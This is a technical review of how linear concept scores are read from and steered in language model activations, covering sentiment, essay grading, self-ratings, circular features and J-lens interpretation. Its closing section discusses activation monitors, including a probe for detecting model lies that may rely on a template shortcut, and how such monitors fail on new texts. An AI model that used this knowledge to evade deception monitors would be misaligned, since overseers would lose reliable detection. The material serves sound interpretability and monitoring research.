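*Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (2025) explicitly assumes that texts further along a sentiment direction express stronger sentiment. It introduced the method that Lyngbaek and colleagues later tested on 19,257 sentences with graded ratings. The sentences came from EmoBank (letters, news and blogs), Facebook posts, and Fiction4, which contains poems by Sylvia Plath, prose by Ernest Hemingway, fairy tales by Hans Christian Andersen and Danish hymns.

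In each corpus, they called a sentence positive if its rating was at least one standard deviation above the average, and negative if it was at least one below. They took the difference in means between these two sets, then scored every sentence, including the neutral ones. For comparison, they scored the sentences with a classifier that other researchers had fine-tuned on tweets.

| | EmoBank | Facebook | Fiction4 |
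|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 10,062 | 2,895 | 6,300 |
| Agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Spearman correlation, sentiment direction | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Spearman correlation, tweet classifier | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The correlations for the sentiment direction are slightly too high because the direction came from the same corpus it was tested on. They were between 0.64 and 0.67 when the direction came from another corpus.

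Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, so EmoBank's annotators disagreed a lot. But EmoBank averages ten annotators per sentence, which cancels much of the noise. If we take alpha as the reliability of one annotator, averaging ten EmoBank annotators or two Facebook annotators gives a reliability of about 0.84. A score that measured the concept perfectly would then correlate with either average at about √0.84 ≈ 0.92, so disagreement between annotators explains only part of the shortfall.

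The tweet classifier shows why a correlation near 0.7 is weak evidence that a score measures small differences in sentiment. Its scores cluster around three values, for negative, neutral and positive, yet it did better than the sentiment direction on Facebook posts. The direction's scores are spread much more smoothly, which helps when plotting the mood of a novel, but smoothly spread scores can still rank texts in the wrong order.

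The same method did worse on arousal (how intense the emotion is) and dominance (how much control a text conveys). The correlation for arousal was 0.67 on Facebook but only 0.42 on EmoBank, and the correlation for dominance was 0.37.

### The bend in the sentiment scale

To test whether sentiment lies on a straight line, Lyngbaek and colleagues also computed directions from negative to neutral and from neutral to positive. If it did, both would match the direction from negative to positive. Instead, the negative, neutral and positive averages formed a triangle, and a plot of the Fiction4 sentences was banana-shaped, with the neutral sentences off to one side.

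For example, such a bend could put the negative average at (−2, 0), the neutral one at (0, 1) and the positive one at (2, 0). The direction from negative to positive lies along the first axis, where the three averages score −2, 0 and 2. The direction from neutral to positive is (2, −1), which gives scores of −4, −1 and 4. The order is the same, but neutral is now 3 above negative and 5 below positive. A stronger bend can change the order too. If the neutral average were at (0, 5), the direction from neutral to positive would be (2, −5), and the neutral average would score −25, below the negative average at −4.

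The sideways dimension may be emotional intensity, which strongly positive and strongly negative texts share. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that emotions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B form a V, with neutral emotions near the point, positive ones along one arm and negative ones along the other. The layout's match with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal was statistically significant in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

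### Essay grades

Essay scoring is a harder test because the score has to match a grade, not just rank the essays. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used student essays on eight assignments and tested on each assignment after training on the other seven. They gave a model the assignment, the essay and an instruction to evaluate either the essay's overall quality or one trait, such as organisation. Each attention block in the model is made up of parallel units called heads, and they fitted a ridge regression to each head's output at the last token.

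They measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which is

κ = 1 − D/D₀

where D is the average squared difference between the predicted and human grades, and D₀ is what that average would be if the same predictions and grades were paired at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Suppose four essays deserve grades of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the score gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The ranking is perfect, so Spearman's correlation is 1. D is 1 and D₀ is 3.5, so kappa is only 0.71.

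The average kappa on new assignments was about 0.65 in both Qwen3-8B and Llama-2-7B, compared with 0.60 for the best earlier system. But Chi and colleagues reported the attention head with the best test result in each model (Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads), so 0.65 is too high. They say the comparison does not show that their method is better. In Qwen3-8B, kappa ranged from 0.54 for writing conventions to 0.71 for overall quality.

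The average kappa for Llama-2-7B fell from 0.65 to 0.53 when the model received only the essay, without the assignment or the instruction. Small neural networks did worse than ridge regression, with an average kappa of 0.55 in Qwen3-8B. Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that the model represents essay quality linearly. But such networks can also represent linear relationships, so their lower result may instead reflect overfitting to the training assignments.

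They also extended the difference in means to graded labels. For every pair of grades, they subtracted the average activation at the lower grade from that at the higher grade, and then added up all the differences. With four grades, most of the terms cancel, leaving

−3μ₁ − μ₂ + μ₃ + 3μ₄

where μ₁ to μ₄ are the average activations at each grade. This uses the middle grades as well as the extremes, but it assumes that the grades are equally spaced.

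The directions for different traits were often similar. On five of the eight assignments, their average cosine similarity was above 0.8 in all three models that Chi and colleagues compared. A score for organisation may therefore mostly measure overall quality, perhaps because the human graders' marks for different traits are also correlated. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) explains that a valid measure must correlate with related measures and be distinct from things it is not meant to measure. Agreement with human grades tests only the first requirement.

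A score can also depend more on whether a particular word appears than on how much of the concept is present. *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings* (2025) compared scores for taste with human ratings of 590 foods and found that "radish with salt" scored too high for saltiness and "broccoli with cream" too high for fattiness.

### Numbers that models give themselves

Activation scores could also be compared with the model's own ratings of itself. Martorell and Bianchi did this for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, using eight models that each had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every reply, they asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to rate itself from 0 to 9, for example on how happy it was. As the rating, they used the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. In one case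 the model answered "5" and this average was 5.29.

Over the ten turns, the average ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the activation scores fell. The ratings and scores should rise and fall together if they measure the same state. On individual turns, Martorell and Bianchi found that even among the cases with a significant positive association, the score over the model's last reply explained only 2.0 percent of the variance in its rating. The score at the first token of the answer to the rating question explained 13.6 percent.

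The question itself seems to account for this difference. Scores at the same position after the user's ordinary next message were as weakly related to the rating as scores over the reply. Asking about happiness moved the activation score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did asking how long the last reply had been. The rating therefore tracks the activations after the question more closely than the state the question was supposed to measure. The stronger relationship may also be partly circular, because the activation at the start of the answer may already represent the digit the model is about to write.

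The ratings were also not specific to their concepts. In only 9 of 32 combinations of model and concept was a rating more strongly associated with its own concept's activation score than with the other three scores. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest score and 0.10 with the wellbeing score. The ratings are still related to the activations, because steering along a concept's direction changed its rating by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points between the negative and positive pushes. Neither specificity nor agreement with the earlier state improved consistently with model size between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters.

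These results are stronger evidence against the ratings than for the activation scores. To check the activation scores, Martorell and Bianchi had the models rewrite replies in, for example, the happiest or the saddest way possible. In every model, the happiest rewrites scored higher than the saddest, and the other three concepts followed the same pattern. But this check compares extremes, so it supports the sign of the score without showing that small differences between ordinary replies are meaningful. The scores may also measure the tone of the reply instead of a state behind it. Without an independent graded measure of that state, we can't tell from the disagreement between the ratings and the activation scores how far off either one is.

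### Reference levels and one-way relations

Definitions settle how mathematical concepts are related, so these concepts allow a test that does not rely on anyone's ratings. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) built a direction, called a concept vector, for each of 201 concepts, such as group, ring and tree. A language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept. The concept vector v_c is the average activation on the texts about concept c minus the average over all the concepts.

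Gangloff measures how much the texts about c involve another concept d by dividing their average score on d by the average score of d's own texts. The result is 0 if they score like the average mathematical text and 1 if they score like texts about d. When scoring one of d's own texts, Gangloff recomputes d's vector without it, because a text would otherwise raise its own score. This scale is easier to interpret than a raw projection, but its zero depends on which texts are in the collection, so adding 50 more concepts from algebra would shift it.

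Every field is a ring, so a text about fields is also about rings, but a text about rings need not involve fields. The ratio should therefore be higher from fields to rings than in the reverse direction. Across 520 such pairs in four models, the ratio was higher in the expected direction only 54 to 59 percent of the time, which is compatible with chance. The ratio did fall steadily as concepts became more distantly related. In one model, it fell from 0.42 for included concepts three steps apart to 0.26 for those five steps apart. Word statistics of the texts showed the same decline, so the decline may reflect shared vocabulary.

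The algebra shows why a projection misses the one-way relation. Leaving aside the recomputed vectors, the ratios in the two directions are

r(c→d) = (v_c·v_d)/‖v_d‖² and r(d→c) = (v_c·v_d)/‖v_c‖²

The numerators are identical, so the ratios can differ only if one vector is longer. For example, if v_c = (3, 1) and v_d = (1, 3), both ratios are 0.6. If v_d is (1, 2) instead, r(c→d) is 1 and r(d→c) is 0.5. The difference looks like inclusion but reflects only length. A concept vector's length measures how far its texts are from the average text, which need not depend on how general the concept is.

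The models do represent which objects belong to which structures. Gangloff trained a probe to distinguish true statements of the form "x is a c" from false ones. It had an AUROC of about 0.85 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 in a 32-billion-parameter one, even on structures absent from the probe's training data and on objects that narrowly fail the definition.

A difference in means can also capture whether an object is an example of a concept, if it is computed from texts other than those used for the ordinary concept vector. Gangloff took questions such as "Is x a c?", read the activation at the name of x, and subtracted the average for objects that are not examples of c from the average for those that are. On new objects, this direction had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89, compared with 0.44 to 0.52 for the ordinary concept vector. The ordinary vector evidently measures closeness of topic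 because it is computed from texts about a topic.

In another of Gangloff's experiments, inserting one sentence about a concept into a text raised the text's score by 0.15 standard deviations, and a second language model detected that the text was now more about the concept. Steering raised the score by 0.21, but the second model detected almost no change. A higher score therefore did not reliably mean more of the concept, at least in text the model wrote while steered.

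### When one axis is too few

A single axis loses information about the circle of weekdays. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around the circle, and we score them along the axis that points to Monday. Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday both score −0.22, and Thursday and Friday both score −0.90, so the score can't distinguish the days in each pair. Rotating the axis separates some of these pairs but gives other distant days similar scores. Two scores, one for each axis of the plane, identify every day.

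Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, provided the main evidence that models use such circles. They call a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. A feature for latitude and longitude might be reducible, since the two could vary independently. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

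"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" looked for features that can't be reduced to separate one-dimensional ones. The researchers grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders and examined the activations each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, days and months appeared in order around circles. The researchers also gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B problems such as "Two days from Monday is". They moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation.

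They also found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that positions between the days represent times between them. The latest follow-up, *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), disputes this. It found that in Llama-3.1-8B, clock times shift a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it equally far along a separate early–late direction changed the prediction by one to two hours.

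Prompts evenly split between two days didn't fill the gaps either. Their activations stayed in line with one of the two days but moved 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. A straight axis could have the same problem, since a score halfway between two class averages need not correspond to a text with half the property. But weekdays are especially likely to have separate states. For colour and temperature, which vary continuously, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that moving along a curve between known values changed the model's output smoothly.

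Other quantities differ in how many dimensions they need. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that bracket depth and a table's column number lie on gently curved paths, with more than 90 percent of the variance along one axis, so a single score loses little information. Row numbers needed up to four dimensions in some models. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) recovered a spherical map of the night sky from several models with around 100 billion parameters, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) suggests that models use curved scales because a curve that ripples through a few extra dimensions keeps neighbouring values easier to tell apart than a straight line does.

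Measuring a pair of opposites can also require two axes. A film review full of both praise and complaints may get the same sentiment score as "This film lasts two hours", because the praise and the complaints cancel. Separate scores for positive against neutral and negative against neutral would distinguish them. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, studied both kinds of comparison for sentiment, politics and depression. In the final layer, representations with many directions retained 14.5 to 56.2 percentage points more of a contrast's squared length than the difference in means did. They acknowledge that some of the extra directions may reflect topic or wording.

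Emotions vary in both valence and arousal, but a single axis captures mostly valence. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) fitted an axis for each in Llama 3.1-8B and found that the directions for 27 emotions formed a rough circle in the plane of those axes. The scores for 44,728 English words correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal, perhaps because how intense a word feels depends on its context.

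Truth directions built from affirmative statements can rank negated ones backwards. Correcting this does not always require a second axis. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found a more general single direction that raised the AUROC on negated statements from 0.079 to 0.954.

### When an approximate ranking is enough

Many uses of a score don't require equal intervals or even a very accurate ranking. If scores and ratings are both normally distributed, a Spearman correlation of 0.68 means that they order about three in four random pairs of texts the same way. That is too unreliable for grading one student's essay, but it could help a reviewer choose which 500 of 10,000 conversations to read first. Averaging over the hundreds of sentences in a chapter largely cancels random errors, but not systematic ones. For example, if ironic sentences are scored as though they were literal, an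 ironic chapter's average score for cheerfulness will still be too high.

Lyngbaek and colleagues tested this defence by asking whether strongly positive and strongly negative sentences are both more intense than neutral ones. On EmoBank, both human ratings and projected scores showed this pattern. But the slopes differed, so the projected scores were enough to show that the relationship exists but not to estimate its size.

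A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that the scores rank texts even approximately by how much of the concept is present, as the paragraphs mixing relevant and irrelevant company sentences showed, so the ranking needs a separate test. A researcher can collect graded ratings for perhaps a hundred texts from the intended source and check whether the scores follow the same order within the upper and lower halves. If they do, isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls, can convert the scores into estimated ratings and correct uneven intervals, though it can't correct a wrong order.

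## What the score reveals about the model's own computation

A concept score can rank texts accurately even if no later layer of the model uses its direction. Many features of a text correlate with a concept without affecting how the model uses that concept, and a probe can use any of them. Supporters of the difference in means argue that their direction has more influence on the output. Supporters of word lists argue that anyone can interpret theirs, and supporters of probes reply that a detector only needs to identify the concept.

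### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and wanted to know which parts of the brain were involved. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of model. A backward model estimates the brain process from the recording, as a probe estimates a concept from an activation, and its weights are called a filter. A forward model describes how the recording changes when the process is active, and that change is called a pattern.

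A filter can give a large weight to a sensor whose signal is statistically independent of the process, because the sensor helps cancel noise in the others. Likewise, in the earlier example, the second coordinate depended only on length, yet the Fisher discriminant, (1, −0.8), gave it a large negative weight. Someone who assumed that large weights mark the coordinates that represent the concept would wrongly conclude that the second coordinate represents negativity.

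Multiplying the filter by the within-class covariance recovers the pattern, because

Σ_W w = Σ_W(Σ_W⁻¹Δμ) = Δμ

In the length example, both variances are 1 and the correlation is 0.8, so the result is (1 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8) = (0.36, 0), which no longer has the misleading weight on the second coordinate. In the main two-dimensional example, the variances are 4 and 0.25 and the probe's weights are (0.5, 4), so the result is (4 × 0.5, 0.25 × 4) = (2, 1), which is the difference in means.

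Haufe and colleagues' own formula needs no labels. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes* describes it as multiplying the weights by the covariance of all the data and dividing by the variance of the scores. With two equally large sets in the main example, this gives (4.5, 2.25)/11.25 = (0.4, 0.2), so each extra point of score goes with an average change of (0.4, 0.2) in the activation. The two sets' average scores are 5 points apart, which again corresponds to a change of 5 × (0.4, 0.2) = (2, 1).

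Regularisation makes the match inexact. At λ = 1, the probe in this example points along (1, 2), and the formula turns it into a pattern along (1, 0.25) instead of (1, 0.5). A researcher who has the labelled texts can avoid this by computing the difference in means directly.

A pattern is easier to interpret than a filter, but it isn't evidence that the model uses the concept. It includes everything that differs between the two sets of texts, such as exclamation marks in happy reviews. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) similarly warn that models for decoding brain recordings cannot in general be read as models of how the brain processes information.

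### Steering at a fixed side effect

Marks and Tegmark found that the difference in means changed a model's verdicts more than a probe did, but it may also have pushed the activations harder. Sadeghi and Becker removed this problem by comparing every direction at the strength that produced the same side effect on neutral text. They measured the side effect on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the push. This divergence is 0 if the probabilities don't change.

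For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in how strongly the model preferred the true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the log-odds of positive against negative words after a review's opening followed by "Overall, the experience was". The directions ranged from close to the Fisher discriminant at small λ to the difference in means at large λ.

| | Best λ for detection | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ (difference in means = 1) | Same, with matched texts |
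|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The ranges include every tested value within one standard error of the best. In all six cases, the directions that steered best were closer to the difference in means than the directions that detected best. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the test at ten depths in each model and found the same pattern in 59 of 60 combinations. They also found it in all six cases with matched texts.

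The finding about sentiment was less stable. In the main experiment, the best detector of sentiment steered about as well as the difference in means, and an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56 percent better. But the researchers computed these directions from the first 120 words of each review and steered on prompts containing only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When they computed the directions from the steering prompts instead, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell from 56 to 31 percent in Qwen. Detection also became slightly less accurate, perhaps because the texts were shorter.

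For Gemma, by contrast, the direction at λ = τ did better (the figure of 1.30) mainly because the difference in means had a weaker effect. Sadeghi and Becker had removed an instruction from the steering prompt to match the texts for truthfulness, and this cut that effect to about a third.

A simple geometric model explains most of the results. It assumes that only the part of a push along the difference in means affects the language model's answer, so the effect is proportional to the push's strength times the cosine similarity between its direction and the difference in means. In the two-dimensional example, the cosine similarity between (0.5, 4) and (2, 1) is 0.55, so a push along the probe's direction has 55% of the effect of an equally strong push along the difference in means. In the language models, the similarity was only 0.25 to 0.46 near the probe end, and equalising the side effect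 allowed a push just 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. The geometric model's predictions correlated at 0.91 or more with the measured effects in every case, but they were too low for some sentiment directions, so other parts of the push sometimes matter too.

This is good evidence that a probe's direction is usually a poor choice for steering. Like any steering result, it is weaker evidence about how the model computes without steering. The comparison also equalises the pushes' side effects only on neutral sentences, so two pushes could still disturb the task by different amounts.

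### Carrying a direction to another model

If two models represent a concept similarly, a direction from one should work in the other after a suitable change of coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of their three models, using 12,800 neutral texts without concept labels.

Yao and colleagues' argument about coordinates implies that probe weights and displacements need different maps between models. The map from the first model to the second transfers displacements, while the transpose of the map from the second model to the first transfers probe weights.

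Across twelve combinations of concept and model pair, the transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probe. For example, if the receiving model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.96, a transferred probe that kept 85 percent would have an AUROC of 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.46 = 0.89. The transferred difference in means kept 44 to 93 percent of the steering effect, and in 11 of the 12 combinations this was a smaller share than the probe kept.

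The two percentages measure different things, though. AUROC has a maximum of 1, which makes losses near the top look small. When measured in standard deviations between the two classes, the probes kept 65 to 79 percent, and their lead over steering held in only 9 of the 12 combinations. The maps also fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, so they may account for some of the loss in steering. Nine combinations were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. These three models seem more alike in how a concept can be read from them than in how it can be changed, but the evidence for this is modest.

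### When a push can change the output

Steering results also vary from text to text. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why by splitting the effect of a small push v into three factors. They choose words that express a concept and call their total probability the concept's expression, P. The change in P is approximately

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Jv is the vector of changes the push causes in the logits, and r is 1 for the concept's words and 0 for all others. J is the Jacobian for one text, whereas the J-lens averages Jacobians over many texts. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability.

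The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push changes the logits relative to one another. The second, responsiveness, equals √(P(1 − P)), so it is 0.5 when P is one half and close to 0 when the concept's words are very unlikely or almost certain. The third, alignment, measures whether the push favours the concept's words over others.

For example, suppose P is 0.2 and a push raises the logits of the concept's words by 0.1 without changing the others. The capacity is 0.04, the responsiveness is 0.4 and the alignment is 1, so P rises by about 0.016. If P is 0.001, the same logit changes raise it by only about 0.0001.

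Shafran and Geva tested the formula on 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They pushed activations along difference-in-means directions in 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84 percent and low responsiveness by 95 percent. When alignment was low, the push could make the concept's words less likely.

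Capacity helps explain why the difference in means steers better than a probe. In a typical text, the output was sensitive to the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1 percent of the dimensions. Difference-in-means directions had 26 percent more capacity than probe directions, and probe directions had 38 percent more than random ones.

Responsiveness can explain why one direction works on some prompts and not on others. Sadeghi and Becker built an "unknown" direction by subtracting the average activation for trivia questions the model could answer from the average for questions it couldn't. Steering along it raised the rate of "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answers varied between samples, but by only 2 to 5 points on questions where the model repeated the same wrong answer.

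Alignment also depends on the context. Shafran and Geva give the example "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". At the last token, the direction for green had more than three times its earlier capacity, but an alignment of only 0.14. At the word "green", seven tokens earlier, its alignment was 0.88, and a push there had 3.2 times the effect on the probability of answering "green". Across texts, the direction that best promoted a concept in one context kept at most 40 percent of its alignment in another, and less than 10 percent in early layers.

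A successful steering test on one set of prompts therefore doesn't establish that a direction is influential in general, nor does a failed test establish that the model never uses it. The measure of expression counts tokens that occurred only in example texts about the concept, so it misses changes in behaviour that don't involve those tokens.

Shafran and Geva also trained "causal probes", whose weights must lie within the 128 directions to which the output is most sensitive. Their median steering performance was 17 to 118 percent better than ordinary probes', depending on the model, and often close to that of the difference in means. Their median detection accuracy was 90.4 percent, against 93.8 percent for ordinary probes. Most of the information a probe needs was therefore available along those 128 directions, although ordinary training doesn't favour them.

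### The part that a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that most of a difference in means may have little to do with what the model says about a concept. To compute each concept vector, the Anthropic team recorded Claude's activation just before its reply to a prompt such as "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then approximated each vector as a positively weighted sum of at most 16 J-lens vectors. This verbalizable part contained only 6 to 7 percent of the variance, but it changed which concept Claude named far more effectively than the remainder did.

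The team also tested whether the remainder's small effect depended on the verbalizable part, since swapping the remainder might lead later layers to work out the concept again and represent it in verbalizable form. When they held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values in every layer, swapping the remainder no longer affected Claude's answer.

The score is the sum of two projections, one on each part of the direction. If the projection on the remainder detects the concept just as well on its own, the score may be accurate mostly because of content that Claude doesn't use when it names the concept. A researcher can test this by computing the AUROC of each projection separately.

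Claude may still use the remainder, though. These experiments measured what Claude reported, and Claude can use a property such as the next word's part of speech even when the J-lens shows no sign of it. The size of the remainder also depends on the limit of 16 words. There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so without a limit they could reconstruct almost any direction.

### Making a direction readable

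A direction defined by a word list is interpretable from the start. When the researcher reads it through the J-lens, its weights also have a causal meaning, because the lens measures an average effect on the output. Shafran and Geva found that the direction that promotes a concept varies greatly between contexts, which limits what this average can explain.

The average also depends on the texts used to compute it. He and colleagues fitted J-lenses on English and Chinese texts and applied both to the same activations in Ministral-3-8B. The two lenses gave different top tokens for 64 to 100 percent of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different texts in the same language disagreed on 1 to 10 percent. In one example from another model, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London. Refitting the lens could therefore change a score that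 counts English words among the top tokens, even if the model and the text being scored stay the same.

A word list also leaves unexplained which sense of a word is responsible for a score. "Bug" has one row in the unembedding matrix for both insects and software faults. He and colleagues' method, Sparse Readout Prism, addresses this by training a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the matrix. Each row becomes the average row plus a few shared features and a residual. Since a weighted token score is a weighted sum of rows, it splits in the same way:

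score = offset + Σ β_i (h·d_i) + residual

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, and β_i is the feature's total weight across the word list. The offset comes from the average row and is zero when the word weights sum to zero. Suppose the row for "happy" is a pleasantness feature plus an emotion feature, and the row for "sad" is an unpleasantness feature plus the same emotion feature. Subtracting "sad" from "happy" cancels the emotion feature and leaves pleasantness minus unpleasantness. An activation with projections of 3 on pleasantness and 1 on unpleasantness therefore has a score of 3 − 1 = 2.

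In one example, given the text "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B produced a logit for "bug" that was 20.37 higher than the logit for "insect". The features' contributions to this difference added up to 20.43, and the largest came from features related to software faults. The match is usually less close. Over 8,009 differences between logits in six models, the features' total had the right sign and an error below half the true value in 72 to 81 percent of cases, depending on the model. The best simpler method for each model met both criteria in 58 to 67 percent of cases.

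For the other cases, too much of the score remains in the residual to trust the explanation. The features also depend on the random start of training. A newly trained dictionary recovered 72 to 75 percent of the related words that two earlier ones had both recovered. The method explains only how the unembedding matrix turns an activation into a score. It doesn't explain how the model arrived at that activation, and it doesn't apply directly to a difference in means or a probe, which aren't built from the matrix's rows.

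For those directions, the researcher has to find the words afterwards. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, tried several ways of doing this. They recomputed Lu and colleagues' Assistant axis, the model's usual average activation minus its average when playing roles, in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Common results were:

| Way of reading the axis | Assistant end | Role-playing end |
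|---|---|---|
| Ranking J-lens tokens | "assistance", "support", "activities", "related" | Chinese for "eternal" and "forever", German "Erotische" |
| Rebuilding the axis from a few J-lens vectors | "recommendations" or "policies" chosen first in 26 languages | Not covered |
| Most similar autoencoder features | Explaining what something is for; assessing requirements | Years and dates; loss; poetic language |
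| Logit lens | Nothing interpretable | Nothing interpretable |

Ranking scores every token separately, so it tends to return several words for the same thing, along with filler such as "related". Rebuilding the axis avoids much of this repetition, because each new word has to account for part of the axis the earlier ones didn't. But the later tokens chosen for English included punctuation and a line break. The rebuilding method also uses only positive weights, so finding words for the role-playing end would require rebuilding the reversed axis.

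Someone who saw these words without knowing where the axis came from might guess that it separates official prose from fiction. That distinction could be a real part of acting as an assistant, or just a difference in style between the two sets of responses. Researchers can use the words to choose what to test, but can't tell from the words alone which explanation is right.

Ranking J-lens tokens suits a difference in means better than a probe. The dot product of a displacement, such as a difference in means, with a token's J-lens vector estimates how adding the displacement would change that token's logit. A probe's weights aren't a displacement, and the ones that cancel noise can move irrelevant words up the ranking. Converting the probe to its pattern first solves this. The pattern's dot product with a token's J-lens vector is, up to a constant factor, the covariance across texts between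 the probe's score and the token's lens score. The top words are those whose lens scores rise with the probe's score, whether or not either score affects the other.

A researcher can also train the probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of raw activations. A penalty that sets most weights to zero leaves a short list of features, each with a description and a weight that the researcher can inspect or delete. The resulting score usually doesn't correspond to a single direction in activation space, because autoencoder features are cut off at zero. The weights also still form a filter, so a negative weight on a length feature may only be cancelling the effect of length on other features. Anything the autoencoder failed to capture is missing from the list.

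The descriptions can also be uninformative. One feature, which was near the Assistant end in 24 of the 31 languages, had a description that amounted to "important nouns, verbs, and other informative words". Another language model wrote these descriptions from mostly English examples, which makes them less reliable for the other languages.

### Detecting without causing

Supporters of probes can accept most of these criticisms, because a detector can be useful without influencing the output. Haufe and colleagues make the same distinction for brain recordings. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a function originates, while a brain–computer interface for a paralysed patient only needs to read the patient's state. A monitor that picks out conversations for human review is more like the interface. Using a causal probe there would lower accuracy by about 3 percentage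 points and add a steering ability that the monitor doesn't need.

Detection and steering can also use different directions in the same system. Sadeghi and Becker used a probe to flag questions that the model was unlikely to answer correctly, and steered towards "I don't know" along the difference in means only on those questions. They compared this with steering on every question, at a strength that lost the same number of correct answers. On questions where the wrong answers varied between samples, steering only on flagged questions raised the rate of "I don't know" by 29 percentage points in LLaMA, 25 in Qwen and 17 in Gemma, compared with 25, 12 and 15 for steering on every question. Flagging questions by the entropy of the first answer token worked better than the probe in LLaMA and worse in Qwen, so the probe was not essential.

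A concept score alone doesn't show why a model did something. If a model refuses a request with a high harmfulness score, it could still have refused because of one suspicious word. To support the claim that the model refused because it represented the request as harmful, a researcher would have to show that changing that representation on the same request removes the refusal, and that shifting the activations in a random direction, with equally large side effects, does not.

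## Whether scores hold up on new texts and prompts

A direction used for monitoring has to keep working when the texts change, whether or not the model itself uses it. Researchers usually build a concept score from short, similar examples, but users may apply it to long conversations, unfamiliar topics or prompts with different instructions. On these, a score that was nearly perfect on held-out examples can perform little better than guessing.

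### Four ways to fail

A score that relies on a shortcut fails on texts where the shortcut no longer predicts the concept. A lie detector in *Rift* (2026) may have this weakness. The researchers collected honest and false answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 12 facts in each of three subjects (geography, science and history). A logistic probe trained on one subject separated lies from honest answers perfectly in the other two. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, and the researchers warn that the probe may have learned the template instead of deception. Testing on a new topic does not rule this out if the format stays the same.

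A score's zero point can also shift. If every text in the new setting starts with an extra instruction, that instruction may shift all the activations, and therefore all the scores, in the same way. The texts then keep the same ranking, but a threshold chosen on the old texts will be too high or too low.

A new format or length can change the activations more unevenly. A direction built at the last token of a sentence on its own may work badly when a question follows the sentence, and the average over a long document can barely reflect a single relevant line.

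Finally, the concept may mean something different in the new setting. "Unpredictable" is praise for a film's plot but a complaint about a car's brakes, so a direction fitted to the first meaning will score the second incorrectly.

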